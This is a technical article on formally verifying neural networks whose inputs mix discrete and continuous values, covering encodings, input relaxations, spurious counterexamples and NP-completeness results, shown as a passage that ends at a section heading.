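# Formal verification of neural networks with mixed discrete and continuous inputs: encoding and its limits

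## What a verification query asks, and where discrete inputs enter

Formal verification of a neural network is the attempt to prove mathematically that no allowed input makes a trained network break a stated property. A lender may want proof that a credit model never changes its decision when only the applicant's sex changes. The engineers of a collision-avoidance system may want proof that its network never advises "clear of conflict" while another aircraft approaches from straight ahead. Testing can find a violation but cannot rule one out, because nobody can try every allowed input. Neural network verifiers are programs that search for a proof, and most assume that each input varies continuously over the real numbers. Many networks also take discrete inputs, such as an occupation, a yes/no flag or a number of children. These must be encoded before a verifier can handle them, and the choice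 of encoding affects both what the answer means and how long it takes to compute.

### Networks, queries and verdicts

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies an activation function to every component of the result. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for rectified linear unit) the activation function is max(z, 0), which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. From two inputs x₁ and x₂ the network computes

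y = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂, 0) − max(−x₂, 0).

The last two terms always sum to x₂, so the output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs.

A verification query consists of a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of outputs. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, state the question in its usual form: is there an x in X such that f(x) lies in Y? The set Y normally describes the bad outcome. The query is satisfiable if some allowed input produces that outcome, which makes the input a counterexample to the property. If no allowed input does, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. For example, suppose that both inputs of Bollig's network lie between 0 and 1, and that the property to prove is that the output stays below 1.2. Y is then the set of outputs of 1.2 or more. The query is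 unsatisfiable because the network outputs the larger of its two inputs, which is at most 1.

A sound verifier never proves a false property. A complete one decides every query if given enough time, whereas an incomplete one may answer "unknown". The field puts more weight on soundness, as the scoring of its annual competition shows. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that a correct verdict earned 10 points, an undecided query nothing, and a wrong verdict a penalty of 150. One benchmark contained only queries with well-hidden counterexamples, so an answer of "unsatisfiable" probably indicated a bug in the verifier. PyRAT's developers claim that their entrant is sound for all its output bounds and complete on ReLU networks. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples the input set, and its developer describes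 its "unsatisfiable" answers as high-confidence but unsound.

Even a sound verifier usually assumes exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) warn in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a proof about the real-valued network may not hold for the deployed one.

### How a verifier reaches a verdict

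A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression over real variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers handle very large ones quickly. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that a typical query would be a linear program if the network had no ReLUs, but that the ReLUs make it NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. In Bollig's network, with inputs between 0 and 1, two of the three ReLUs are stable, because the argument x₂ is never negative and the argument −x₂ is never positive. A verifier can replace each of these ReLUs with a linear function. The third ReLU is unstable because its argument, z = x₁ − x₂, can take either sign.

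A linear program cannot represent r = max(z, 0) exactly, but it can enclose the function's graph in a triangle. For z between −1 and 1, the triangle is defined by r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ (z + 1)/2. Maximising the output r + x₂ under these constraints gives 1.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The triangle allows r = 0.5 there, although the true value is 0. The bound of 1.5 is correct but too loose to rule out an output of 1.2.

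A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. One extra variable δ, which may only be 0 or 1, makes the description of the ReLU exact:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ δ, r ≤ z + 1 − δ.

With δ = 0 the constraints force r = 0 and z ≤ 0, and with δ = 1 they force r = z and z ≥ 0. The maximum output drops to its true value, 1, which settles the query. Bunel and colleagues give the general form, in which the lower and upper bounds of z replace −1 and 1, so a verifier needs those bounds before it can write the program. Exactness can require more computation, because in the worst case the solver tries both values of δ for every unstable ReLU in the network.

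An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied when its atoms are statements of some theory, here linear inequalities over the reals. A ReLU with input z and output r becomes a disjunction in which either z ≤ 0 and r = 0, or z > 0 and r = z. The solver searches through the choices between these cases, and an arithmetic procedure checks whether the inequalities chosen so far can all hold together. Bunel and colleagues describe two early verifiers that worked this way, Planet and Reluplex. Planet fixes the case of one ReLU after another and checks each partial choice for feasibility. Reluplex first satisfies the linear constraints, then repairs ReLUs whose input and output do not match, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it too many times.

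Bound propagation doesn't use a general-purpose solver. In its simplest form, it passes intervals through the network. In the example, r and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This calculation ignores the fact that a large x₂ makes r small. Linear bounds partly account for this. Substituting r ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 bounds the output by (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5. For the lower bound of an unstable ReLU, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a line αz, where the verifier can adjust the slope α between 0 and 1 to tighten the result. Bound propagation is sound and runs well on graphics processors, but it is incomplete, and neither 2 nor 1.5 is a tight enough upper bound to answer the example query.

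Branch and bound makes the verifier complete. The verifier splits the query into cases, bounds each one, discards those in which the bound rules out a violation, and splits the rest again. In the example, the output is x₂ when z ≤ 0 and x₁ when z ≥ 0. Both are at most 1, so the output cannot reach 1.2 and the property holds. Elsaleh and colleagues describe the process as a tree search that ends when one leaf yields a real counterexample or every leaf is excluded. With n unstable ReLUs the tree can have as many as 2ⁿ leaves, so tight bounds near the root are valuable. A verifier can split on the sign of a ReLU's argument or divide the input set into pieces; *Closing the Loop* (2026) lists both as standard methods. Most current verifiers use branch and bound, and Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are special cases of it.

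### Why the standard query is continuous

The definition of a query does not require X to be continuous. The habit of treating it as continuous comes from the problems the field first worked on. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, verification began with networks that act as controllers in autonomous systems and later expanded to include robustness, the requirement that a small change in an input should not change the output much. Robustness became prominent when researchers found that imperceptible changes to an image's pixels could alter a network's classification.

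In both settings, the input set X is a box, with one lower and one upper bound per input and no link between the inputs. A controller reads distances, angles and speeds, and a safety property holds over a range of each. *ACAS Xu*, the oldest benchmark in the field, has five such measurements as inputs, and each of its properties consists of five intervals and a condition on the advisory. To account for sensor noise, the intervals surround a measured state, as in the formulation for learned controllers in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). For an image, each pixel value may rise or fall by up to a small amount ε. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple query in the older version of the field's common query language, and it consists only of bounds on individual inputs and one comparison between two outputs.

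Boxes suit the solvers because they add two inequalities per input to a linear program and give interval propagation the bounds it needs to start. Most benchmarks also use boxes. The 2025 competition's benchmarks had between one and about 1.2 million effective input dimensions, and most concerned images, sensor readings or control states.

Pixels are also discrete, because image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. Treating them as continuous does little harm, since a brightness of 127.4 is meaningful and close to two valid values, whereas a value between two occupations has no meaning.

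### Where discrete inputs arise

Personal data are the most familiar source of discrete inputs. Bollig illustrates a fairness property with a network that grants or refuses loans based on features such as age, gender and salary. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses census data on income, in which the class of worker has nine categories and the weekly working hours have 99 possible whole-number values. One-hot encoding gives each category its own position in the input, so the network receives more numbers than the data has variables.

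Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, verified malware classifiers that use 2,381 features of a file, only five of which they count as continuous. The others include the machine type, whether the file has a debug section, how often each byte value occurs, and well over a thousand features derived from hashes, which are numbers computed from a name or label. The usual robustness query lets every input vary by up to ε. They object that such a change is meaningless for a binary feature, since a file either has a debug section or doesn't.

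Networks used in control and planning can take both discrete and continuous inputs. A collision-avoidance system bases each advisory on measured distances and angles and on the previous advisory, which comes from a short fixed list. In planning, a network may choose actions based on a state made up of counts and positions. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, aim to prove such action policies safe when the state variables are bounded integers.

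Text is discrete because it is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a finite vocabulary, but verifiers seldom work on tokens directly. In the competition's *safeNLP* benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into a vector. The benchmark's proposers generated rewordings of a sentence and used the smallest box containing all the rewordings' vectors in a 30-dimensional space as the input set. The verifier has to prove the property for the whole box, although only finitely many of its points correspond to rewordings.

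These inputs differ in structure, and an encoding has to reflect the difference. A categorical input takes one of finitely many unordered values, such as "self-employed" or "government employee", with nothing halfway between them. An integer input takes whole-number values in a bounded range, and their order and distances matter, so 40 working hours are closer to 38 than to 10. A binary input has only two values, so a single number, 0 or 1, can represent it. Categorical inputs such as postcodes and machine-type identifiers can look like integers, so a numeric value in the data doesn't always indicate an integer input.

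Discrete weights and activations are a separate matter from discrete inputs. Engineers often store weights or activations as 8-bit integers, or in the extreme case as one of two values, to save memory and energy. The competition has a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with weights of +1 and −1, but their inputs are ordinary photographs whose pixels may vary within a box. Conversely, a credit model with a dozen categorical inputs usually has ordinary real-valued weights. Discrete inputs change only the set X, while discrete weights change the network's arithmetic. Verifiers for networks with discrete weights often rely on bit-vector logic, integer programming or purely Boolean solvers, as Cordeiro and colleagues note.

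Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between data as people understand them and the real vectors that a verifier handles. In their example, an input takes the values Yes and No, coded as 0 and 1. An exact query requires the input to equal 0 or 1, but each such "or" adds considerably to the work of verification. Most users therefore allow any value between 0 and 1, including values such as 0.97 that have no meaning.

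Treating discrete inputs as continuous can produce spurious counterexamples. Suppose both inputs to Bollig's network are yes/no flags. The larger of two flags is always 0 or 1, so the output can never lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Over the full box, however, a verifier finds x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 with an output of 0.5, and correctly reports the query satisfiable. This counterexample is spurious because no real case has these inputs. Checking the four legal combinations one at a time would avoid the error, but twenty flags have more than a million combinations. Every encoding of a discrete input therefore raises the questions of what a verdict on the encoded query implies about the real inputs and how much computation the solver needs.

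## Numerical codes for categories and integers, and the points between them

*Comparative Study on the Performance of Categorical Variable Encoders* (Zhu, Qiu and Fu, 2024) defines an encoder as a function that maps each value of a discrete variable to a vector of fixed length. That vector is the value's code. Whoever trains the network chooses the encoder, and a verification query must use the same one. The code is usually a single number, a one-hot vector, a thermometer vector or a learned embedding, and all of these leave gaps between the legal codes.

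### Four ways to write a discrete value

The simplest code is a single number. An integer input can enter the network unchanged, but engineers usually rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, mapping a value v between a and b to (v − a)/(b − a). *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists three other conventions, used for the brightness i of a pixel in well-known image classifiers: i/255 − 0.5, 2i/255 − 1, and i minus the mean of the training images. If the verification query uses a different convention from the network, its input set may leave out legal inputs, and even a correct proof will not cover them.

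A one-hot code for a variable with k possible values has k positions, with a 1 at the position of the actual value and 0 elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues give the example of seasons, where spring is (1, 0, 0, 0), summer is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. Any two of these codes differ in exactly two positions, so all pairs of seasons are equally far apart.

A thermometer code suits ordered values. Given thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_B, bit i is 1 exactly when the value is at least τᵢ. A legal code is therefore a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s, and only B + 1 of the 2^B possible bit patterns are legal. The table shows three codes for an integer n between 0 and 3.

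| n | Single number, rescaled | One-hot | Thermometer (thresholds 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | 1/3 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 2/3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 3 | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, use thermometer codes for numerical features and one-hot codes for categories, in networks built from Boolean logic gates. They divide each numerical feature into at most 20 ranges, so two ages in the same range share a code. Two thermometer codes differ in as many bits as there are thresholds between their values. A limit of ε steps between two values is therefore simple to encode, by requiring that whenever bit k of either code is 1, bit k − ε of the other is also 1. Their solver works only on bits, so values between 0 and 1 cannot occur. They still need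 a "well-formedness" constraint, because otherwise the solver could return the thermometer pattern (0, 1, 0) or give one person two occupations.

An embedding represents each category as a vector of numbers, which are learned together with the network's weights. Guo and Berkhahn (2016), in *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables*, predicted daily sales for 1,115 Rossmann shops. Their embedding represented each shop with 10 numbers, where a one-hot code would need 1,115. Categories that affect the output similarly tend to end up close together after training.

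A useful code is also one-to-one, but preprocessing can break this property unnoticed. *Representable but Unlearned* (Khodagholi and Yousefi, 2026) examined predictors for chemically modified siRNA, short RNA molecules that silence genes. A preprocessing filter set 44 feature columns to zero, which left 165 distinct measured conditions with only 90 different codes. Any predictor that uses only these codes must give the same output for conditions that share a code, whatever its weights. A verifier can't distinguish those conditions either, so a counterexample at a shared code applies to all of them.

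### An embedding is a linear layer on a one-hot code

Let E be the matrix whose j-th column is the embedding of category j, and let eⱼ be the one-hot code of that category. Multiplying a matrix by eⱼ picks out its j-th column, so E eⱼ is the embedding. Guo and Berkhahn accordingly describe an embedding as an extra layer of linear neurons on top of a one-hot input. If the next layer has weights W and constants b, then

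W(E eⱼ) + b = (WE) eⱼ + b,

and the single matrix WE does the work of both layers. The network with the embedding and the network with the one-hot input compute the same function on every legal input.

The same argument applies to every other code. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any encoder φ and any first-layer weights W, a one-hot network can reproduce the first layer exactly. For categories v₁, …, v_k, its first-layer weight matrix has the columns Wφ(v₁), …, Wφ(v_k). For example, if the seasons are coded 1 to 4 and the network multiplies the code by w, the one-hot weights are w, 2w, 3w and 4w.

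Their theorem is about what a network can represent, and training may not find these weights. In their experiments on synthetic data, networks with one-hot codes made larger errors than networks with the ideal code when each category had few training samples. The gap shrank towards zero as the number of samples grew.

Because of this identity, a verification tool that doesn't support table lookups can still handle an embedding. The user makes the one-hot code the input and places E in front of the network as an ordinary linear layer.

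### The legal inputs and two relaxations

Suppose a network has m discrete inputs and some continuous ones. The set of legal inputs is then a product

X = C₁ × C₂ × … × C_m × B,

where Cᵢ is the finite set of codes for the i-th discrete input and B is the box of continuous inputs. Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, write the inputs of decision-tree ensembles in this form, with an interval for each numerical feature and, for each category, bits that sum to 1. Geometrically, X consists of separate copies of B, one for each combination of discrete values.

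The box relaxation lets every number in a code vary independently between its lowest and highest legal values. A one-hot code of length k becomes the cube [0, 1]^k, which has 2^k corners, only k of them legal. For k = 3, the illegal corners include (0, 0, 0), which stands for no category, and (1, 1, 0), which stands for two at once. Ranzato and colleagues illustrate the danger with two one-split trees that classify people coded as white, (1, 0), or black, (0, 1). The trees predict the same class as each other on both legal codes but different classes at the illegal point (0, 0).

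The simplex relaxation adds the condition that the non-negative entries sum to 1. The corners of the simplex are exactly the legal codes. A linear function takes its minimum and maximum over the simplex at corners, so the relaxation would not change either value if the network were linear. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, use a product of simplices as the input domain for one-hot data, which also lets them tighten the constraints for each ReLU. For an integer coded as a single number, the corresponding relaxation is the interval from its lowest to its highest value.

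The simplex is more familiar in a network's outputs than in its inputs. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) introduces it for classifiers, where a vector such as (0.2, 0.05, 0.75) gives the predicted probability of each class. As an input, the same vector would describe a person who is 20% nurse, 5% carpenter and 75% teacher.

The simplex is the smallest convex set that contains every legal code, so no convex relaxation is tighter. The point (1/2, 1/2, 0) lies halfway between two legal codes, and a convex set contains the segment between any two of its points. Linear inequalities on the inputs can't exclude this point without also excluding one of those codes. To exclude it, a verifier must use integer variables or split the query into cases.

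The choice of relaxation also matters for embeddings. E maps a mixture of one-hot codes to the same mixture of embedding vectors, so it maps the simplex to the smallest convex set containing those vectors. Discarding the one-hot input and bounding each component of the embedding separately usually gives a larger set. For a single-number code, however, such as the seasons numbered 1 to 4, both approaches give the same interval, from 1 to 4, so rewriting the code as one-hot after training does not tighten the relaxation.

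### A true property that the relaxation cannot prove

A small network shows how much a relaxation can lose. It has a one-hot input (x₁, x₂, x₃), an integer input n in {0, 1, 2, 3} and a continuous input t in [0, 1], and it computes

y = |x₁ − x₂| + x₃ + |n − 1.5| + 0.2t.

Like Bollig's network for the maximum of two numbers, it needs only one layer of ReLUs. Because |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0), four ReLUs produce the two absolute values. Two more pass x₃ and t through unchanged, since neither is ever negative. The output layer adds the six results, with a weight of 0.2 on t and 1 on the rest.

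To prove that y is at least 1.4, the verifier searches for an allowed input with y below 1.4. Each of the three one-hot codes makes |x₁ − x₂| + x₃ equal to 1. The term |n − 1.5| is 0.5 when n is 1 or 2, and 1.5 when n is 0 or 3. The smallest output on any allowed input is 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, so the property holds.

On the relaxed input set, a verifier can choose x = (1/2, 1/2, 0), n = 1.5 and t = 0. Both absolute values and y are then 0. The relaxed query is therefore satisfiable, but its counterexample is spurious. The error comes entirely from relaxing the inputs, since this calculation treats every ReLU exactly. The table below gives the exact range of y over several input sets.

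| Allowed inputs (t always in [0, 1]) | Smallest y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|
| x one-hot, n a whole number | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| x one-hot, n anywhere in [0, 3] | 1 | 2.7 |
| x in the simplex, n a whole number | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| x in the simplex, n anywhere in [0, 3] | 0 | 2.7 |
| x in the box, n anywhere in [0, 3] | 0 | 3.7 |

Relaxing either discrete input alone loses the proof, because the minimum falls to 1 or to 0.5, both below 1.4. The simplex gives a tighter upper bound on y than the box does. This network is a convex function of its inputs, so its maximum over the simplex and the interval lies at a legal corner, and the relaxed maximum of 2.7 is exact. A verifier could therefore use the simplex to prove that y never exceeds 3. The box relaxation yields a spurious counterexample to that property, because the box also contains (1, 0, 1), where a person belongs to two categories and y can reach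 3.7.

### What a verdict on the relaxed query proves

Every legal input belongs to the relaxed set, so if the relaxed query is unsatisfiable, no legal input violates the property. A satisfiable relaxed query proves only that some point in the relaxed set violates it. If that point is legal, it is a counterexample to the property. Otherwise, the query over legal inputs remains unresolved. Relaxation therefore preserves soundness but loses completeness, even when the verifier is complete for continuous inputs.

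Running the network on the reported point does not reveal the problem. In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), a solver that relaxes the ReLUs accepts a candidate counterexample only after an exact evaluation of the network confirms the violation. This check catches errors caused by the relaxation. In the example above, however, the network does output 0 at x = (1/2, 1/2, 0), n = 1.5, t = 0, so the candidate passes. The user has to check separately that the input is a legal code.

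The user can then round the point to a nearby legal input. A point of the simplex rounds to its nearest corner, which is the category with the largest entry, and n rounds to the nearest whole number. If the rounded input violates the property, it is a real counterexample. If it doesn't, the user has learned only that this one legal input satisfies the property. In the example, four combinations are equally near, (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) with n = 1 or n = 2, and all of them give y = 1.5, which satisfies the property but doesn't prove that it holds for every legal input.

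Rounding a relaxed counterexample can miss a real violation, as a stricter version of the property shows. Suppose y must be at least 1.6. This is false, because n = 1 and t = 0 give y = 1.5. A verifier might still return the relaxed counterexample x = (1/2, 1/2, 0), n = 0.4, t = 0, where y = 1.1. Rounding gives n = 0 and y = 2.5, which satisfies the property.

### Why training leaves the gaps open

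In Bollig's definition a network is a function on all real vectors, so it has an output at (1/2, 1/2, 0) whether or not that point means anything. The training data contain only legal codes and don't determine what the output there should be. A second network makes this concrete:

y* = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 0.5 + max(1 − n, 0) + max(n − 2, 0) + 0.2t.

On a one-hot code, the first three terms sum to 1. The next three terms give 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, as |n − 1.5| does. The two networks therefore agree on every legal input, and testing or training on legal inputs would reveal no difference between them. Over the simplex and the interval, however, the smallest value of y* is 1.5. The relaxed query for y* is unsatisfiable, which proves the property, while the relaxed query for y produces a spurious counterexample. Whether the relaxation succeeds depends on how the network behaves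 between legal inputs, which nobody intended and which doesn't affect its accuracy.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, measured this freedom in trained networks that read one-hot DNA. They note that test sequences are also one-hot, so a network can generalise well while behaving arbitrarily off the simplex. They computed the angle between the simplex and the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest. The angle exceeded 45 degrees at about 10 to 20% of sequence positions and 60 degrees at about 5 to 15%. Larger random initial weights made the effect stronger. Most angles clustered around zero, however, so the functions behaved less arbitrarily off the simplex than they could have.

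Those measurements concern directions that leave the simplex, which matter most for the box relaxation. The interior of the simplex has no training data either, because each position in a DNA sequence is encoded as a corner. Biologists use interior points to represent the frequencies of the four nucleotides at one position across many sequences, but a network trained on individual sequences has never received such an input.

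A legal code can also be missing from the training data. If no training example has a certain occupation, its one-hot entry is always 0 and the data never affect the weights attached to it. Khodagholi and Yousefi found a similar case in one of their graph networks, where four types of connection never occurred in training, so 8,192 parameters had no effect on any training prediction. A violation at such a code is real, because an applicant may have that occupation and the deployed network will produce an output for them.

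### Image pixels, where relaxation is customary

Pixel brightness is a whole number, but researchers routinely treat it as continuous without comment. Robustness benchmarks often let each pixel change by up to 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is eight brightness levels. A pixel of brightness p can then take the 17 values from p − 8 to p + 8, or fewer near the ends of the scale. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, there can be up to 17^784 allowed images, a number with 965 digits. Verifiers replace each pixel's 17 values with the interval that contains them.

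Relaxing integer pixel values to intervals is mild because any point in an interval is within half a brightness level, or about 0.002, of a legal value, whereas each of the first two entries of (1/2, 1/2, 0) must change by 0.5 to reach a one-hot code. Most users also want to prove robustness, and a proof over the intervals covers all integer images.

Counterexamples are less reliable because small rounding errors add up. If a neuron has 784 weights of size 1, rounding every pixel by half a level can shift its weighted sum by as much as 1.5. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an attack that treats pixels as real numbers and rounds at the end. According to the paper, rounding should slightly reduce the attack's quality, but a search over integer images, changing one pixel at a time, can repair the loss. The paper also notes that rounding rarely matters for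 attacks that change pixels by 10%, but has too large an effect to ignore here because this attack makes much smaller changes.

Bu and colleagues tested 20 tools for generating misclassified images, and 14 lost some of their results when the images were converted to integer values. The early verifier Planet found a real-valued counterexample for every image tested, but only 46% of the images still had one after conversion. Another verifier, MIPVerify, found real-valued counterexamples for 42% of its images, but none were still counterexamples after conversion. The tools ran on different networks and settings, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The software dates from 2019 or earlier, but its age doesn't affect Bu and colleagues' conclusion that a verifier complete for real-valued images becomes incomplete for the classifier people actually use, which accepts only integer images.

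Part of the error is easy to avoid by choosing a radius that is a whole number of brightness levels. A radius of 0.3 corresponds to 76.5 levels, so the outermost half-level on each side contains no legal value. When Bu and colleagues reduced the radius to 76/255 for one attack, that attack's small conversion loss disappeared.

### When a single number makes ranges meaningless

A value halfway between two brightness levels is harmless because brightness levels have an order and a distance between them. Unordered categories have neither, even when each is coded as a single number. Guo and Berkhahn give the example of coding red, blue and yellow as 1, 2 and 3, although blue is neither greater than red nor the average of red and yellow.

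Range constraints on a categorical code depend on an arbitrary numbering. Suppose a robustness query for a credit model lets an applicant's occupation code vary by 1 around the value 5. The query then compares the applicant with people in occupations 4 and 6, but listing the occupations in a different order would change which occupations those are. A verifier can therefore answer the query correctly without showing anything of interest about the model.

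Intervals also can't express most sets of categories. For nine categories, they can describe only 45 of the 511 non-empty sets. Zhu and colleagues describe the same problem in decision trees, where no single threshold separates spring and autumn from the other two seasons if the seasons are numbered 1 to 4. In a verification query, the smallest interval that contains spring (1) and autumn (3) also contains summer (2). If the query was meant to cover only spring and autumn, checking that the verifier's counterexample is a whole number would not catch the mistake, because summer's code is a whole number too.

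Even when categories have a natural order, that order may not suit the property in question. December and January are adjacent months, but their codes are 12 and 1. Guo and Berkhahn observe that January is closer to June than to February if months are compared by their number of days.

A network already trained on numbered categories can still be verified, but each query has to fix the code to one permitted value. With a one-hot input, the user can instead select any subset of categories by setting the entries for the excluded categories to 0. The simplex over the remaining entries is then the smallest convex set containing the permitted codes, and the order of the categories in the file no longer affects the query.

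## What discrete inputs do to computational complexity

An exact query over the legal codes has no spurious counterexamples, but it can take much longer to answer than its relaxation. Complexity theory describes how computation grows with the length of the query, which is the number of digits needed to write down the network and the sets X and Y. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of that length. The class NP contains the yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

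### The continuous query is already NP-complete

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (*Reluplex*, 2017) stated that verifying a ReLU network over continuous inputs is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, 2021) agreed with the result but found gaps in the proofs of both NP membership and NP-hardness.

Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, since running the network on it confirms the violation. However, a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they did not show that a short counterexample always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of each ReLU's phase (active if its argument is at least 0, inactive if it is at most 0). Once the phases are fixed, every layer is linear, so a linear program can decide in polynomial time whether some allowed input produces those phases and a bad output. The extended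 version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), uses this argument to show that a satisfiable query always has a short counterexample, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution of polynomial length.

The same argument gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with a fixed number of ReLUs. With ten ReLUs, for example, a verifier can solve one linear program for each of the 1,024 combinations of phases, however many inputs the network has.

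To show that the problem is hard, Katz and colleagues translated 3SAT into it. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", and the problem is to find truth values that make every clause true. The network has one input per variable and computes for this clause

c = 1 − max(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃), 0).

If the inputs are 0 or 1, c is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. With m clauses, these values sum to m exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. The construction thus starts with discrete inputs, and the difficult step is making continuous inputs behave the same way.

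Katz and colleagues tried to force each input x to be close to 0 or 1 by adding the expression max(ε − x, 0) + max(x − 1 + ε, 0), with a small ε, and requiring its value to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement. If all inputs are 1/2, the three terms of each clause sum to 1.5, every c equals 1, and the query is satisfiable even if the formula is contradictory.

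Sälzer and Lange replaced the expression with an exact one, and Katz and colleagues later published a different fix. Sälzer and Lange also proved the result even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

### Bounded integers keep the query in NP

Verification remains NP-complete when some inputs are integer or categorical. The certificate is longer because it lists the value of every discrete input as well as the phase of every ReLU. An integer between a and b adds about log₂(b − a + 1) bits, and a category with k values adds about log₂ k. Fixing these values and phases leaves a linear program in the continuous inputs, so the mixed query is in NP. It is also NP-hard because a query without discrete inputs is a special case. Bollig also shows NP-completeness for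 a logic in which a user can write "x = 0 or x = 1" directly.

The query would stay in NP even with unbounded integer inputs. Fixing only the phases leaves linear constraints in which some variables must be integers. Sälzer and Lange note that deciding whether such constraints have a solution is NP-complete.

Bollig classifies proving a property as coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Here "no" means that the network violates the property, and a counterexample is the certificate. When the property holds, no kind of certificate is known that is always short, whether the inputs are discrete or continuous.

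### Discrete inputs are hard even without ReLUs

Verification queries are NP-complete in general whether the inputs are continuous or discrete, so discrete inputs change the complexity only in special cases. The table compares inputs that can take any value between 0 and 1 with inputs that must be exactly 0 or 1.

| Unstable ReLUs | Condition on the outputs | Inputs in [0, 1] | Inputs in {0, 1} |
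|---|---|---|---|
| None | One inequality | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| None | Several inequalities | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| One | One inequality | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Any number | One or several inequalities | NP-complete | NP-complete |

When every ReLU is stable, the network is linear over the input set and the continuous query is a linear program. But if the network computes y = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ with whole-number weights, and the query is whether some x in {0, 1}ⁿ gives y = b, then answering it means deciding whether some of the weights add up to exactly b. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

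With binary inputs, weights 5, 9, 13 and 21, and b = 20, the query is unsatisfiable because the sixteen possible sums include 18 and 21 but not 20. If the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the weighted sum y can take any value from 0 to 48, and x = (0, 0, 0, 20/21) gives exactly 20. When the weights are positive, the relaxed query can be decided just by checking whether b lies between 0 and the sum of the weights.

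The condition y = b is difficult to check because it combines two inequalities, y ≤ b and y ≥ b. For y ≥ b alone, the verifier can set each input to 1 if its weight is positive and to 0 otherwise, then check whether the resulting y is at least b. For one-hot inputs, it can choose the category with the largest weight for each variable separately.

A single ReLU can combine the two inequalities into one. Let z = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ − b, and let the network compute |z| = 2 max(z, 0) − z. The query is whether this output can be at most 1/2. Two linear programs, one for each phase of the ReLU, decide this when the inputs are continuous. If the inputs must be 0 or 1, |z| is a whole number, so the query is satisfiable exactly when z can be 0, and deciding that is again subset sum. The polynomial-time algorithm for networks with few ReLUs therefore does not extend to discrete inputs.

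Subset sum is hard only if the weights are numbers with many digits. A program can keep a list of the distinct sums reachable with the inputs so far and update it for each new input. For 100 inputs with whole-number weights between 0 and 127, the list never has more than 12,701 entries.

Queries with many output conditions are hard even with short weights. In one of Sälzer and Lange's constructions, the only ReLUs are those that force the inputs to be 0 or 1. Each clause has its own output, such as x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃), which must be at least 1. If the query can restrict the inputs to 0 and 1 directly, those ReLUs are unnecessary. Removing them leaves a linear network with weights of 0, 1 and −1, and the query is still NP-complete. Relaxing the inputs to the interval [0, 1] gives no information, because setting them all to 1/2 makes every output 1.5, which satisfies the relaxed query for any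 formula.

### When there are few combinations

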